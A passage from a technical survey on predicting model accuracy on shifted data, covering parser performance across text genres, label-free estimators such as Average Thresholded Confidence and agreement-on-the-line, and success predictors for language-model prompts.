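| 20 | 0.61 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The correlation of 0.79 is weaker evidence than it looks, because 2,343 sentences yield at most five separate blocks of about 500. With five points, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in nine. With blocks of 100, which provide more data points, the system could tell roughly which blocks were harder, but it badly underestimated how much harder they were. Its forecasts ranged only from 0.89 to 0.92, while the true scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.95.

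Ravi and colleagues tried to correct this. The parser had scored 90.48 on the sentences used for fitting. For the *Journal* test sentences as a whole, the system forecast a rise to 90.85, but the true score was 91.13. They therefore moved every forecast further in the same direction, by (91.13 − 90.85)/(90.85 − 90.48) = 0.757 times the predicted change. They also doubled each block's distance from the average forecast.

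The Brown corpus was the real test, because neither the parser nor the forecasting system had learned from it. The unadjusted forecast for the whole Brown test set was 88.48. The adjustment lowered it to 86.96, 0.6 points above the true score of 86.34. This is a good result, but luck may have helped. The factor of 0.757 is the ratio of two small gaps, 0.28 and 0.37 points. Scores for single sentences vary by about 10 points, so an average over 2,343 of them has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and another sample of *Journal* text could easily have given quite a different factor.

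Before adjustment, the forecast error on Brown text was larger for blocks of 500 sentences than for blocks of 100, whereas on the *Journal* it kept falling as blocks grew. The forecasts for Brown were too high overall, and larger blocks do not remove that bias.

In their last experiment, Ravi and colleagues used the system to choose between three versions of another parser, which differed only in their training text. The new material was 1,866 sentences of news from the Chinese agency Xinhua, translated into English.

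| Training text | Score on *Journal* | Forecast for Xinhua | True score on Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | 88.25 | 85.1 | 79.14 |
| Translated news | 83.00 | 87.0 | 84.84 |
| Both | 88.00 | 89.4 | 85.14 |

The forecasts ranked the three versions correctly, while a developer relying on the *Journal* scores would have picked the worst one. This is modest evidence, since a random ordering of three is right one time in six. The forecasts were also 2 to 6 points too high. A developer who needed a score of at least 85 would have accepted all three versions, though only one reached it.

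### Which texts are hard depends on the parser

Zhang and Wang (2009), in *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text*, ran five parsers on 97 pieces of the Brown corpus, each about 250 sentences long. For each piece they calculated the average sentence length, the share of words missing from the *Journal* training text, and the share of sequences of three word classes missing from it. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy, and the last column is for a regression on all three.

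| Parser | Sentence length | Unknown words | Unknown sequences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikel | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| MST | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| Malt | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| ERG | −0.61 | −0.31 | −0.08 | 0.81 |

Long sentences barely affected MST and Malt, which learn their grammar from data, but they hurt ERG, whose grammar linguists wrote by hand and which often finds no analysis for a long sentence. Unfamiliar sequences of word classes hurt MST and Malt but barely affected ERG. A single ranking of texts from easy to hard would therefore be wrong for some of these parsers, so forecasters have to fit their forecasts to the system they are using. Zhang and Wang concluded that a parser's performance is "largely predictable" from the three measures, but they fitted and scored each regression on the same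 97 pieces. The last column therefore shows how well the measures fit known results and does not test forecasts on new pieces.

Plank (2010), in *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains*, repeated the analysis with three parsers on 95 Dutch Wikipedia articles, and the results partly differed. Unknown sequences of word classes, the best predictor for three of Zhang and Wang's parsers, had almost no correlation with accuracy in Dutch. Sentence length was also a weak predictor. Perplexity was the best predictor, with correlations of −0.68 for MST, −0.57 for Malt and −0.33 for Alpino, a parser with a handwritten Dutch grammar.

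Those figures exclude three articles about cycling races, which consisted mostly of long lists of past winners. With them included, the correlation for Malt was 0.04 instead of −0.57. Malt and Alpino did very well on the lists, while MST had its lowest scores there. Plank had filed the articles under sport, but they were unusual because of their form. A forecast of accuracy on "sport" based on ordinary match reports would have been too low for Malt and Alpino and too high for MST. Removing two other unusual articles weakened the correlation to −0.34 for Malt and −0.12 for Alpino, so a handful of texts strongly influences these results.

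In *Effort of Genre Variation and Prediction of System Performance*, Wang and Xia (2012) extended the method of Ravi and colleagues from parsing to Chinese word segmentation and part-of-speech tagging. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program has to divide the text into words before most other processing. On the Chinese Penn Treebank, which contains several genres, they found that the predicted scores were close to the actual ones.

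### Text similarity and human labels

A forecaster can measure how far a text is from the system's training text, instead of listing features that might make it hard. Plank and van Noord (2011), in *Effective Measures of Domain Similarity for Parsing*, compared several such measures with labels assigned by people. One of their best methods uses a topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur in the same documents and describes each article by the share of its words in each group. The distance between two articles is the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If one article is 80% finance and 20% sport, and another is 30% finance and 70% sport, the distance is |0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7| = 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 2.

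They tested the measures by using them to choose training text. For each of 22 *Wall Street Journal* articles, they trained a parser on the most similar articles in the rest of the corpus and measured its accuracy. With only about 300 training sentences, parsers trained on articles chosen by the topic measure averaged 74.3%, compared with 70.6% for articles chosen at random. The advantage fell to about one point with 9,600 sentences and disappeared when nearly the whole corpus was used.

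Plank and van Noord found that choosing articles by human labels, either genres such as "letters" and "essays" or the newspaper's own subject keywords, did little better than choosing at random. Some of this may be due to the labels they had. There were 76 keywords, so few articles shared the right ones. The genre labels may have been too broad, because if most of the newspaper is ordinary news, picking another news article at random is hardly different from picking any article at random. The result shows that these particular labels were poor guides within one newspaper, but it is weaker evidence about human categories in general.

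Broader categories did much better. Plank and van Noord mixed the *Journal* articles with biomedical abstracts and texts from the Brown corpus, and removed the source labels. On a test set of biomedical abstracts, a parser trained on 19,000 sentences chosen by topic similarity scored 86.8%, which was not significantly different from the 86.6% scored by a parser trained on the biomedical collection itself. A parser trained on all 77,000 sentences scored only 81.6%.

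Two equally good measures can disagree about which texts are similar. Plank and van Noord compared articles by their topics and by their word frequencies. The two methods led to similar accuracy, but only about 41% of the articles selected by each were the same. It is therefore risky to treat the nearest texts under one measure as a natural category.

Choosing good training text is also a different task from forecasting errors. Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), whose study Plank and van Noord describe, came closer to forecasting. They compared pairs of domains and found that the accuracy of word-class labelling fell roughly linearly as the distance between the domains grew. But distance from the training text cannot be the whole explanation if some kinds of text are harder than others even for a system trained on them.

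### Separating genre from topic and annotation style

Rehbein and Bildhauer tested whether a parser does worse on some newspaper genres because it was not trained on them or because they are harder to parse. They used the German daily *taz*, whose editors had labelled articles as interviews, letters, commentaries and so on. A parser trained on ordinary reports scored 93.2% on news agency messages but only 87.7% on commentaries. With smaller training sets of 50,000 words, switching from reports to the matching genre raised the score on agency messages from 89.9% to 90.7%, and on commentaries from 83.3% to 83.8%. The gap between the two stayed at almost seven points, so commentaries seem to be harder in themselves.

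The only measure significantly related to accuracy across genres was how unpredictable it is whether a word comes before or after the word it depends on. Rehbein and Bildhauer call this finding preliminary because their test sets were small. Unknown words did not explain the differences in accuracy. Commentaries had the lowest share of them, at 12.9%, and agency messages had 16.3%. Sentence length did not fully explain the differences either, since documentaries had the longest sentences but scored higher than interviews, letters and commentaries.

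Rehbein and Bildhauer also tried to control for topic by choosing test articles with similar topics within each genre. They did not match topics across genres, so a difference between interviews and letters could still be due to topic. A later experiment in the same paper suggests how much this matters. They picked new test articles from each genre, with topics as different as possible from those of the first set, and used them to test the parser trained on reports.

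| Genre | Accuracy on first articles (%) | Accuracy on articles with other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency messages | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Portraits | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Documentaries | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| Interviews | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| Letters | 88.0 | 87.1 |
| Commentaries | 87.7 | 90.6 |

Interviews gained four points, and commentaries moved from last place to third. In the first column, the five genres other than agency messages are within two points of each other. A forecast from the first set that interviews would be harder than portraits would have been wrong for the second. Agency messages were easiest both times, so that difference looks more robust. The new articles may differ from the old ones in more than topic.

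Rehbein and Bildhauer found that choosing a parser's training text by topic raised accuracy in all six genres. Choosing it by grammatical similarity, which they had expected to be the best guide to a genre, gave a significant improvement only for letters. However, they had matched the topics directly to the test articles, and when they tried the same parsers on new articles, only agency messages still showed a significant gain. They concluded that topic similarity may help to adapt a parser to a new domain but not to a new genre.

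Differences in *annotation style* can produce apparent errors unrelated to the text. Annotators follow rules about, for example, which word a phrase depends on. If the annotators of a new corpus follow different rules, a parser will lose points on sentences that it analyses just as before. This is a form of concept shift, and no measure of the new text can detect it. Zhang and Wang cite earlier work that attributed many of the errors in moving parsers between corpora to such differences. These differences may also have affected Ravi and colleagues' forecasts for Xinhua, which were furthest off, by six points, for the version of the parser trained only on the *Journal*. That version had not been trained on the conventions of the translated-news corpora.

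Comparisons of existing corpora show that accuracy varies with the kind of text, and that simple measures correlate with some of this variation. To find out whether genre itself is responsible, researchers would need texts on the same topics in several genres, with similar sentence lengths, annotated under the same rules. Rehbein and Bildhauer knew of no earlier study of parser adaptation that had tried to separate genre from domain.

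Parsers have become more accurate, but they still do worse on unfamiliar text. By 2022, the best neural parsers scored over 95 on news but around 88 on biomedical and web text. The test sets differ, but this gap is no smaller than the five points between the *Journal* and Brown in 2008, even though the newer parsers build on language models trained on large amounts of varied text.

Some of the older measures are hard to apply to today's large language models. These models split rare words into familiar pieces, so hardly any word counts as unknown, and their developers seldom publish the training text that a forecaster would need to compare with new inputs. Distance between embeddings is one substitute, since texts from the same domain tend to cluster together, but a forecaster would still have to check that the model in question makes more errors on more distant texts.

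## Experiments that estimate accuracy on a new dataset without labels

A controlled experiment lets researchers choose how the inputs change, which a comparison of existing corpora does not. They usually train a classifier on source data, set aside some labelled source examples, and pick a target dataset that differs from the source in a known way. They hide the target labels and run an estimator on only the target inputs and the classifier's outputs for them. Then they use the hidden labels to calculate the true accuracy and compare it with the estimate. After many rounds with different datasets or classifiers, they can report the estimator's average error in percentage points.

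Since no estimator works for every kind of shift, the results depend heavily on the target datasets. Synthetically corrupted datasets are the easiest to produce. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the ImageNet photographs, which gives 95 datasets without any new labelling. The corruptions change the images but not their correct labels, so this is covariate shift almost by construction. However, most changes that affect a deployed system are unlike these corruptions.

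Re-collected datasets, such as the second ImageNet test set, contain new images gathered by the original procedure. Related datasets show the same objects in sketches or from odd angles. The BREEDS datasets use ImageNet's class hierarchy to test classifiers on new subpopulations. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise other breeds as dogs.

The *WILDS* datasets come from real applications and are the closest to deployment. They include wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from other hospitals, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by new reviewers. Several things can change at once in these datasets, which makes it harder to tell why an estimator failed.

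### Thresholding a model's confidence

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and its *confidence* is the highest of these. The simplest estimator uses the average confidence on the target data as the estimated accuracy. This works if the classifier is calibrated on the target data, but neural networks seldom are after a shift. Difference of confidences, a method from 2021, starts with the accuracy on the source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. It can still work when the classifier is overconfident, if it is equally overconfident on both datasets.

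Garg and colleagues introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) in 2022. It works as follows.

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out source examples.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals that error.
3. Report the share of target examples with confidence above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Here is a small example with ten inputs from each dataset. The forecaster does not see the last column.

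| Source confidence | Right? | Target confidence | Right? (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.99 | yes |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.94 | no |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.91 | yes |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.86 | yes |
| 0.90 | no | 0.78 | no |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| 0.85 | yes | 0.72 | no |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.65 | no |
| 0.60 | no | 0.55 | no |

The source error is 20%, and two of the ten source examples have confidence below 0.80, so the threshold can be set at 0.80. Five of the ten target examples are above it, so the estimated accuracy is 50%, which is correct. Average confidence gives an estimate of 81%. Difference of confidences gives 74%, because it subtracts the 6.4-point drop in average confidence from the source accuracy of 80%.

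ATC was right even though it misjudged two target examples. The answer at 0.94 was above the threshold but wrong, and the answer at 0.75 was below it but right, so the two mistakes cancelled. In general,

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of confident wrong answers − share of hesitant right answers,

where "confident" means above the threshold. On the source data, the two shares are equal because of how step 2 sets the threshold. On the target data, their equality is an assumption. If the answers at 0.99 and 0.96 had also been wrong, the true accuracy would have been 30%, and the estimate would still have been 50%.

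Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The table shows average errors in percentage points for one version of ATC, which uses a score based on all the probabilities (negative entropy) instead of the highest probability. The middle column gives the error of the best of four earlier methods on each dataset.

| Target data | Best earlier method | ATC |
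|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected or redrawn | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), corrupted | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images (*WILDS*) | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Cell images (*WILDS*) | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews (*WILDS*) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments (*WILDS*) | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subpopulations | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subpopulations | 23.5 | 11.4 |
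| Objects, new subpopulations | 29.3 | 18.3 |

On the four *WILDS* datasets, ATC was only 1.1 to 1.6 times as accurate as the best earlier method, so the headline figure comes mostly from less realistic shifts. ATC failed most clearly on new subpopulations, where its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points across the four BREEDS datasets, although every other method did worse.

An estimator tuned on one kind of shift was still inaccurate on another. Garg and colleagues used labelled data from shifts within familiar subpopulations to fit a correction for difference of confidences. On new subpopulations of living things, the correction reduced the method's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC averaged 10.2 without any correction.

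They also proved that ATC works in a simplified task with two features. One feature always indicates the right class, while the other usually does but is sometimes misleading. The classifier uses both, and it makes errors and has low confidence only on examples where the second feature is misleading. Within this group, the threshold makes the number of high-confidence errors equal the number of low-confidence right answers, so the two stay equal even if the group makes up more of the target than of the source. This balance can fail if the first feature becomes weaker in the target, because fewer examples in the group then get a low-confidence right answer and ATC overestimates the accuracy.

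### Disagreement between models

Agreement with a second parser was the best single feature in Ravi and colleagues' forecasts of parser accuracy. A 2021 method, generalized disagreement equality, estimates error directly from disagreement. The researcher trains two classifiers on the same data with different random seeds and uses the share of target inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error.

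The estimate is accurate only if the classifiers make some of the same mistakes, but not too many. Suppose two classifiers each have a 20% error rate on a task with two classes. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of inputs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so the estimated error is too high. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, and the estimated error is zero. Their disagreement rate equals their error rate only if they share exactly half of their errors.

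Lu and colleagues found that the method consistently underestimated the error on corrupted images, by 15 to 34 points on average across three collections. Their classifiers started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared too many mistakes. This limitation is serious because developers now routinely start from pretrained models.

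Other methods compare many classifiers. For some shifts, classifiers' accuracy on the target rises linearly with their accuracy on the source, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that this line can be used to predict a new classifier's target accuracy from its source accuracy. But fitting the line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when the pattern holds, the rate at which two classifiers agree, which can be measured without labels, tends to follow nearly the same line from source to target. Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 80% of source inputs and 66% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 90% and 78%. The line is then target = 1.2 × source − 30, so a classifier with 85% source accuracy should have about 72% target accuracy. In practice, researchers first rescale the percentages to make the relationship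 straighter. The method assumes that the accuracies lie on a line and that agreement follows the same one.

### Transport and dispersity

A classifier that sends too many target inputs to one class is probably making errors, even if it is confident about each. Confidence Optimal Transport (Lu et al., 2023) uses this imbalance to estimate the error. It assigns a label to each target input, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the source data, and chooses the assignment that makes the classifier's average probability for the assigned labels as high as possible. The estimated error is one minus that average.

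For example, a message sorter whose source data were half billing and half support gives four new messages billing probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Its average confidence is 87.5%, for an estimated error of 12.5%. The transport method has to assign "support" to two of the four messages, so it chooses the third and the last, which have the lowest billing probabilities. Its estimated error is the average probability that the classifier gave to the labels not assigned, which is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1)/4 = 27.5%. If billing messages have grown to three-quarters of the total, the extra 15 points are a mistake, because the method assumes that the mix of labels has not changed. It also assumes that the classifier was calibrated on the source data.

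In Lu and colleagues' experiments, which tested only synthetic corruptions, the method's average errors on three collections of corrupted images were 1.8, 2.8 and 2.9 points, compared with 4.6, 4.5 and 5.1 for ATC. The method needs more data than ATC and worked best with at least ten target examples per class. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a related estimator, which also uses the training data's label mix as its reference. Most of its errors stayed below 10 points, and the errors did not clearly grow as the mix of predicted labels moved away from that reference. Average confidence was more sensitive to such changes.

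*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that measure confidence, *dispersity* (how evenly the predictions spread over the classes) or both. The best on average was the nuclear norm. It is calculated from a table of the classifier's outputs, with a row for each input and a column for each class. The score is the sum of the table's singular values (which measure how much it varies in independent directions), divided by the largest possible sum. The example below has four inputs and two classes, A and B.

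| Outputs | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain of A, two certain of B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four certain of A | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All four undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nuclear norm gives a lower score to the classifier that always answers A, while average confidence does not. But if all four inputs are A, that classifier is perfect and the lower score is misleading. Deng and colleagues tested this by making some classes rarer than others. Scores that use dispersity became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many examples as the most common class, but average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy.

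Nuclear norm scores can't be read directly as accuracies, so Deng and colleagues converted them by fitting a line to corrupted datasets whose labels they knew. Most of their real-world test sets fell close to this line. Across their tests of a fixed classifier on many datasets, a linear fit using the nuclear norm accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% using ATC.

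### Reweighting over groups that people define

Mandoline, a 2021 method by Chen, Goel and colleagues, uses human knowledge about what has changed. The user writes short rules that divide the inputs into groups, such as "contains a negation" or "longer than 50 words". Mandoline compares how common these groups are in the source and the target, and reweights the labelled source results to match. This is the reweighting formula for covariate shift, applied to the groups each input belongs to rather than to the full input. It assumes that the user's groups capture every change that affects accuracy.

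Later comparisons are a poor test of how well Mandoline would do with groups chosen by someone who knows the application. Garg and colleagues had no information about what had changed in their datasets, so they ran Mandoline with a single grouping based on the classifier's own confidence. More recent comparisons use a similar reweighting baseline.

Mandoline also cannot correct for faults in the data, such as a broken sensor that changes the inputs but not what they depict. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses cases where the population changes and the data is also faulty.

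### Recent comparisons

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these methods and a new one, FRAP, on 18 sets of shifted images. FRAP blends the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It then measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend and, as in ATC, uses a threshold chosen on source data to turn this agreement into an estimated error. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

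| Method | All 18 sets | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, natural shifts | Satellite images | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement of two models | 14.9 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 25.1 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 14.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 12.4 |

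FRAP had the lowest average error, but its lead over thresholded transport was only 0.2 points, and it was the best method on six of the 18 sets. Average confidence, one of the weakest methods overall, was far better than FRAP on digits. An operator with a new kind of data would not know which column resembles her data.

When Li and colleagues replaced the probabilities from CLIP, the outside model, with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Much of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold.

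ATC's average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14 points in Li and colleagues' comparison, but about 4 in Garg and colleagues' experiments and 5 in Lu and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used classifiers saved at different stages of training, which may explain part of the difference. An estimator's published error therefore depends on the classifiers tested as well as the datasets, and may not carry over to another team's model.

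*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested estimators on an easier task, ranking classifiers by their accuracy on a target dataset. It covered ten estimators, 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. It scored each estimator by rank correlation, which compares only the predicted and true orders and is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal. Here are the results for four estimators on nine of the datasets.

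| Target data | ATC | Agreement-on-the-line | Thresholded transport | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, re-collected | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Online comments | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.78 |
| Tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
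| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 0.45 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.50 |
| X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.33 |

Nine of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none did on the wildlife camera images. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied mostly on corruptions, where the methods do best. Many of those studies also compared only models with the same architecture, which is an easier task.

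The nuclear norm did much worse here than in Deng and colleagues' tests, which came out in the same month. Its correlation for ranking classifiers on re-collected ImageNet images was 0.26 here and 0.94 in their tests, and on the wildlife cameras it was 0.10 here and 0.88 in theirs. The two teams used different sets of models, and Deng and colleagues scored the wildlife classifiers by F1. ATC fell sharply in their tests, from an average of 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.55 on three real-world datasets. Neither study gives good grounds for calling one estimator the best.

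### Confident errors and reversed rankings

The last three rows of the table come from datasets with a *spurious correlation*, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the source data but doesn't determine it. For example, most blond people in a collection of celebrity portraits are women, and classifiers trained on it tend to label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. These wrong answers fall above ATC's threshold, and too few right answers fall below it to balance them. Garg and colleagues' theorem covers a spurious feature that is misleading more often in the target than in the source, but it assumes a simple classifier that has low confidence in the right proportion of cases where the features conflict. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks trained on such data.

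The transport method's strongly negative correlations probably have another cause, its assumption that the target has the same mix of labels as the source. Each of these three target datasets contains only one class, such as waterbirds, while the source contains two. The method therefore penalizes a classifier that correctly answers "waterbird" every time for overusing that label, and scores it worse than a classifier that makes mistakes.

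The other estimators can still work when the data contains only one class. Yu and colleagues tested five methods on separate classes from a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which had no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation for each class was between 0.64 and 0.79. They concluded that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

Spurious features can also reverse the relationship between source and target accuracy. Suppose three classifiers detect pneumonia in X-rays from a hospital where most of the sickest patients are X-rayed with a portable machine. The more a classifier relies on signs of that machine, the better it does there. If the three score 80%, 85% and 90% at the first hospital, they might score 76%, 70% and 64% at one that uses portable machines for everyone. The classifier with the highest source accuracy would then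 be the worst choice for the new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), a study of the pitfalls of noisy data, takes its title from this kind of reversal. Ravi and colleagues' parsers are a small example in text, since the version that scored highest on the *Wall Street Journal* scored lowest on Chinese news.

Agreement between classifiers does not reveal this, because two classifiers that rely on the same machine will agree even when both are wrong. This may explain the negative correlations for agreement-on-the-line on tissue slides and X-rays, though Yu and colleagues did not test this. A forecaster could check whether source and target accuracies lie on a rising line by labelling some target data, but the method is meant to avoid that labelling.

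### Ranking cities and product categories

Only two of the 29 datasets in *ODP-Bench* contain text. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested whether indirect signals can show where a text classifier will do better or worse. They used tweets from 15 American cities, labelled as offensive or not, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, labelled as positive, neutral or negative. They trained or prompted a classifier with data from one city or category and estimated its accuracy on the others. In their main method, a second model predicts whether the classifier will be right on each text, and the estimated accuracy is the share of texts predicted to be right. The table shows average rank correlations with the true accuracies.

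| Signal | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its own labels | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Error predictor: linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Error predictor: RoBERTa (a 2019 language model) | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Error predictor: GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Error predictor: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Error predictor: Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |

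Gemma gave the best ranking of cities in the tweet data but no useful ranking of product categories in the review data, so choosing it for its results on tweets would not have helped with the reviews.

Rammouz and colleagues conclude that rankings are reliable when the true accuracies differ enough and the second model's predicted errors match the classifier's real ones. Accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories, so small estimation errors could easily reorder the categories. Chance also affects the "true" order, because an accuracy of 70% measured on each category's 3,000 reviews has a standard error of 0.8 points.

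To test the first condition, they added errors to the classifier's predictions to widen the gaps between domains. Correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. In one version, they added errors only where the second model had already predicted them. This almost guaranteed a better match, so the version with randomly placed errors is better evidence.

The poor result for semantic drift is weak evidence against measures of text similarity. The study measures semantic drift by comparing the predicted label's embedding with those of the possible labels. Unlike Plank and van Noord's topic measure, this signal doesn't compare the new texts with the training texts.

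*Operadic consistency* (2026) estimates a language model's accuracy at answering questions from a score for how consistent its answers are. On four sets of questions, the researchers fitted a line between this score and accuracy for 11 models and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. The predictions were off by about 3 points on average. This is more accurate than most of the image results, but the task is different because the other 11 models had already answered the same questions and had their answers graded. The method can therefore save the work of grading a new model on an old dataset, but someone about to deploy a system usually needs to know how an existing model will do on new inputs. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to train a more general evaluator that estimates a model's performance from differences between its source and target data, including for models the evaluator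 has not seen. The evaluator still has to learn from past cases with known results, so its estimates for a new kind of shift depend on how closely that shift resembles the old ones.

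## Experiments that predict success on a single prompt or task

Rammouz and colleagues estimated a classifier's accuracy in each city from a second model's predictions of whether the classifier would succeed on each text. Such a model is called a *success predictor*, or assessor. Its individual predictions are also useful, for example for sending a prompt to a stronger language model when the first one will probably fail. A success predictor can work well on prompts like those it was trained on, but it usually does much worse on other kinds.

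### Training a success predictor

A developer builds a success predictor in four steps.

1. Run the language model on prompts with known answers, and record a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.
2. Describe each prompt by a list of numbers, or features, such as its length or its embedding.
3. Fit a second model that estimates the probability of success from these features.
4. Compare its estimates with the results on prompts it has not seen.

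The second model can be as simple as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total t into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Suppose the only features are prompt length in hundreds of words and the number of negations, and the fitted total is 2 − 0.5 × length − 0.8 × negations. A 200-word prompt with one negation has a total of 0.2 and a 55% chance of success. A 50-word prompt without negations has a total of 1.75 and an 85% chance.

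Most of these experiments report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three successes have estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two failures have 0.6 and 0.3, the success has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC does not measure calibration, so a predictor that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49 has an AUC of 1 even though its estimates are poorly calibrated.

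In step 4, the developer can set aside prompts at random, so that the test contains the same kinds of prompt as the training data, or she can set aside every prompt of one kind, such as all the arithmetic problems. The second test is closer to what happens when users bring a new kind of request.

### A new model on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, ran both tests and also wanted to avoid repeating step 1 in full for every new language model. They trained their predictor on the results of many earlier models, so it needs only a new model's successes and failures on about 100 reference prompts. If a new prompt closely resembles a reference prompt on which the model failed, the predictor can lower its estimate of the model's chance of success.

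The experiments used two collections of prompts. KindsOfReasoning has 37,529 prompts from 22 datasets, which 14 OpenAI models had answered. The predictor learned from the earlier models' results and had to forecast those of four versions of GPT-4. The second collection was part of the HELM-Lite benchmark and covered 4,285 prompts and 30 models, with models from Anthropic and Meta used for testing.

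On familiar kinds of prompt, the method did only slightly worse than a predictor built for the new model alone. Building that predictor for KindsOfReasoning required the new model's results on more than 26,000 prompts. Choosing the 100 reference prompts at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

All the predictors generally did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, such as causal reasoning or legal questions. For some kinds, even the predictor trained on the new model's full results did poorly, and one trained on only the 100 reference results sometimes beat it. Some choices that had worked on familiar prompts also stopped working. OpenAI's embeddings were usually the best features for familiar prompts, but they often did worse than Word2vec, an older and simpler method, on unfamiliar ones. When arithmetic was the unfamiliar kind, the version with randomly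 chosen reference prompts had an AUC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. A developer who picks the version that does best on familiar prompts may therefore pick a bad one for new kinds. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest choosing on prompts that differ from both the training and the test data.

Part of the drop may occur because predictors can improve their AUC on the familiar test by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from, which helps much less on a dataset they have never seen. Pacchiardi and colleagues shuffled all their datasets together for the familiar test, so their predictors could have benefited from this. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 90% of dataset A and 40% of dataset B, which are equally large. A predictor that knows only which dataset each prompt comes from has an AUC of 0.77 on the combined data, but 0.5 within either dataset, because it gives every prompt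 in that dataset the same estimate.

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that language models have low inherent predictability, and suggest that randomness in the models' answers may limit how well their success can be predicted. Randomness is a poor explanation for the drop on unfamiliar prompts, since it should affect familiar prompts too. The researchers also acknowledge that other features might predict success better, which seems the more promising explanation.

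### Rating what each prompt demands

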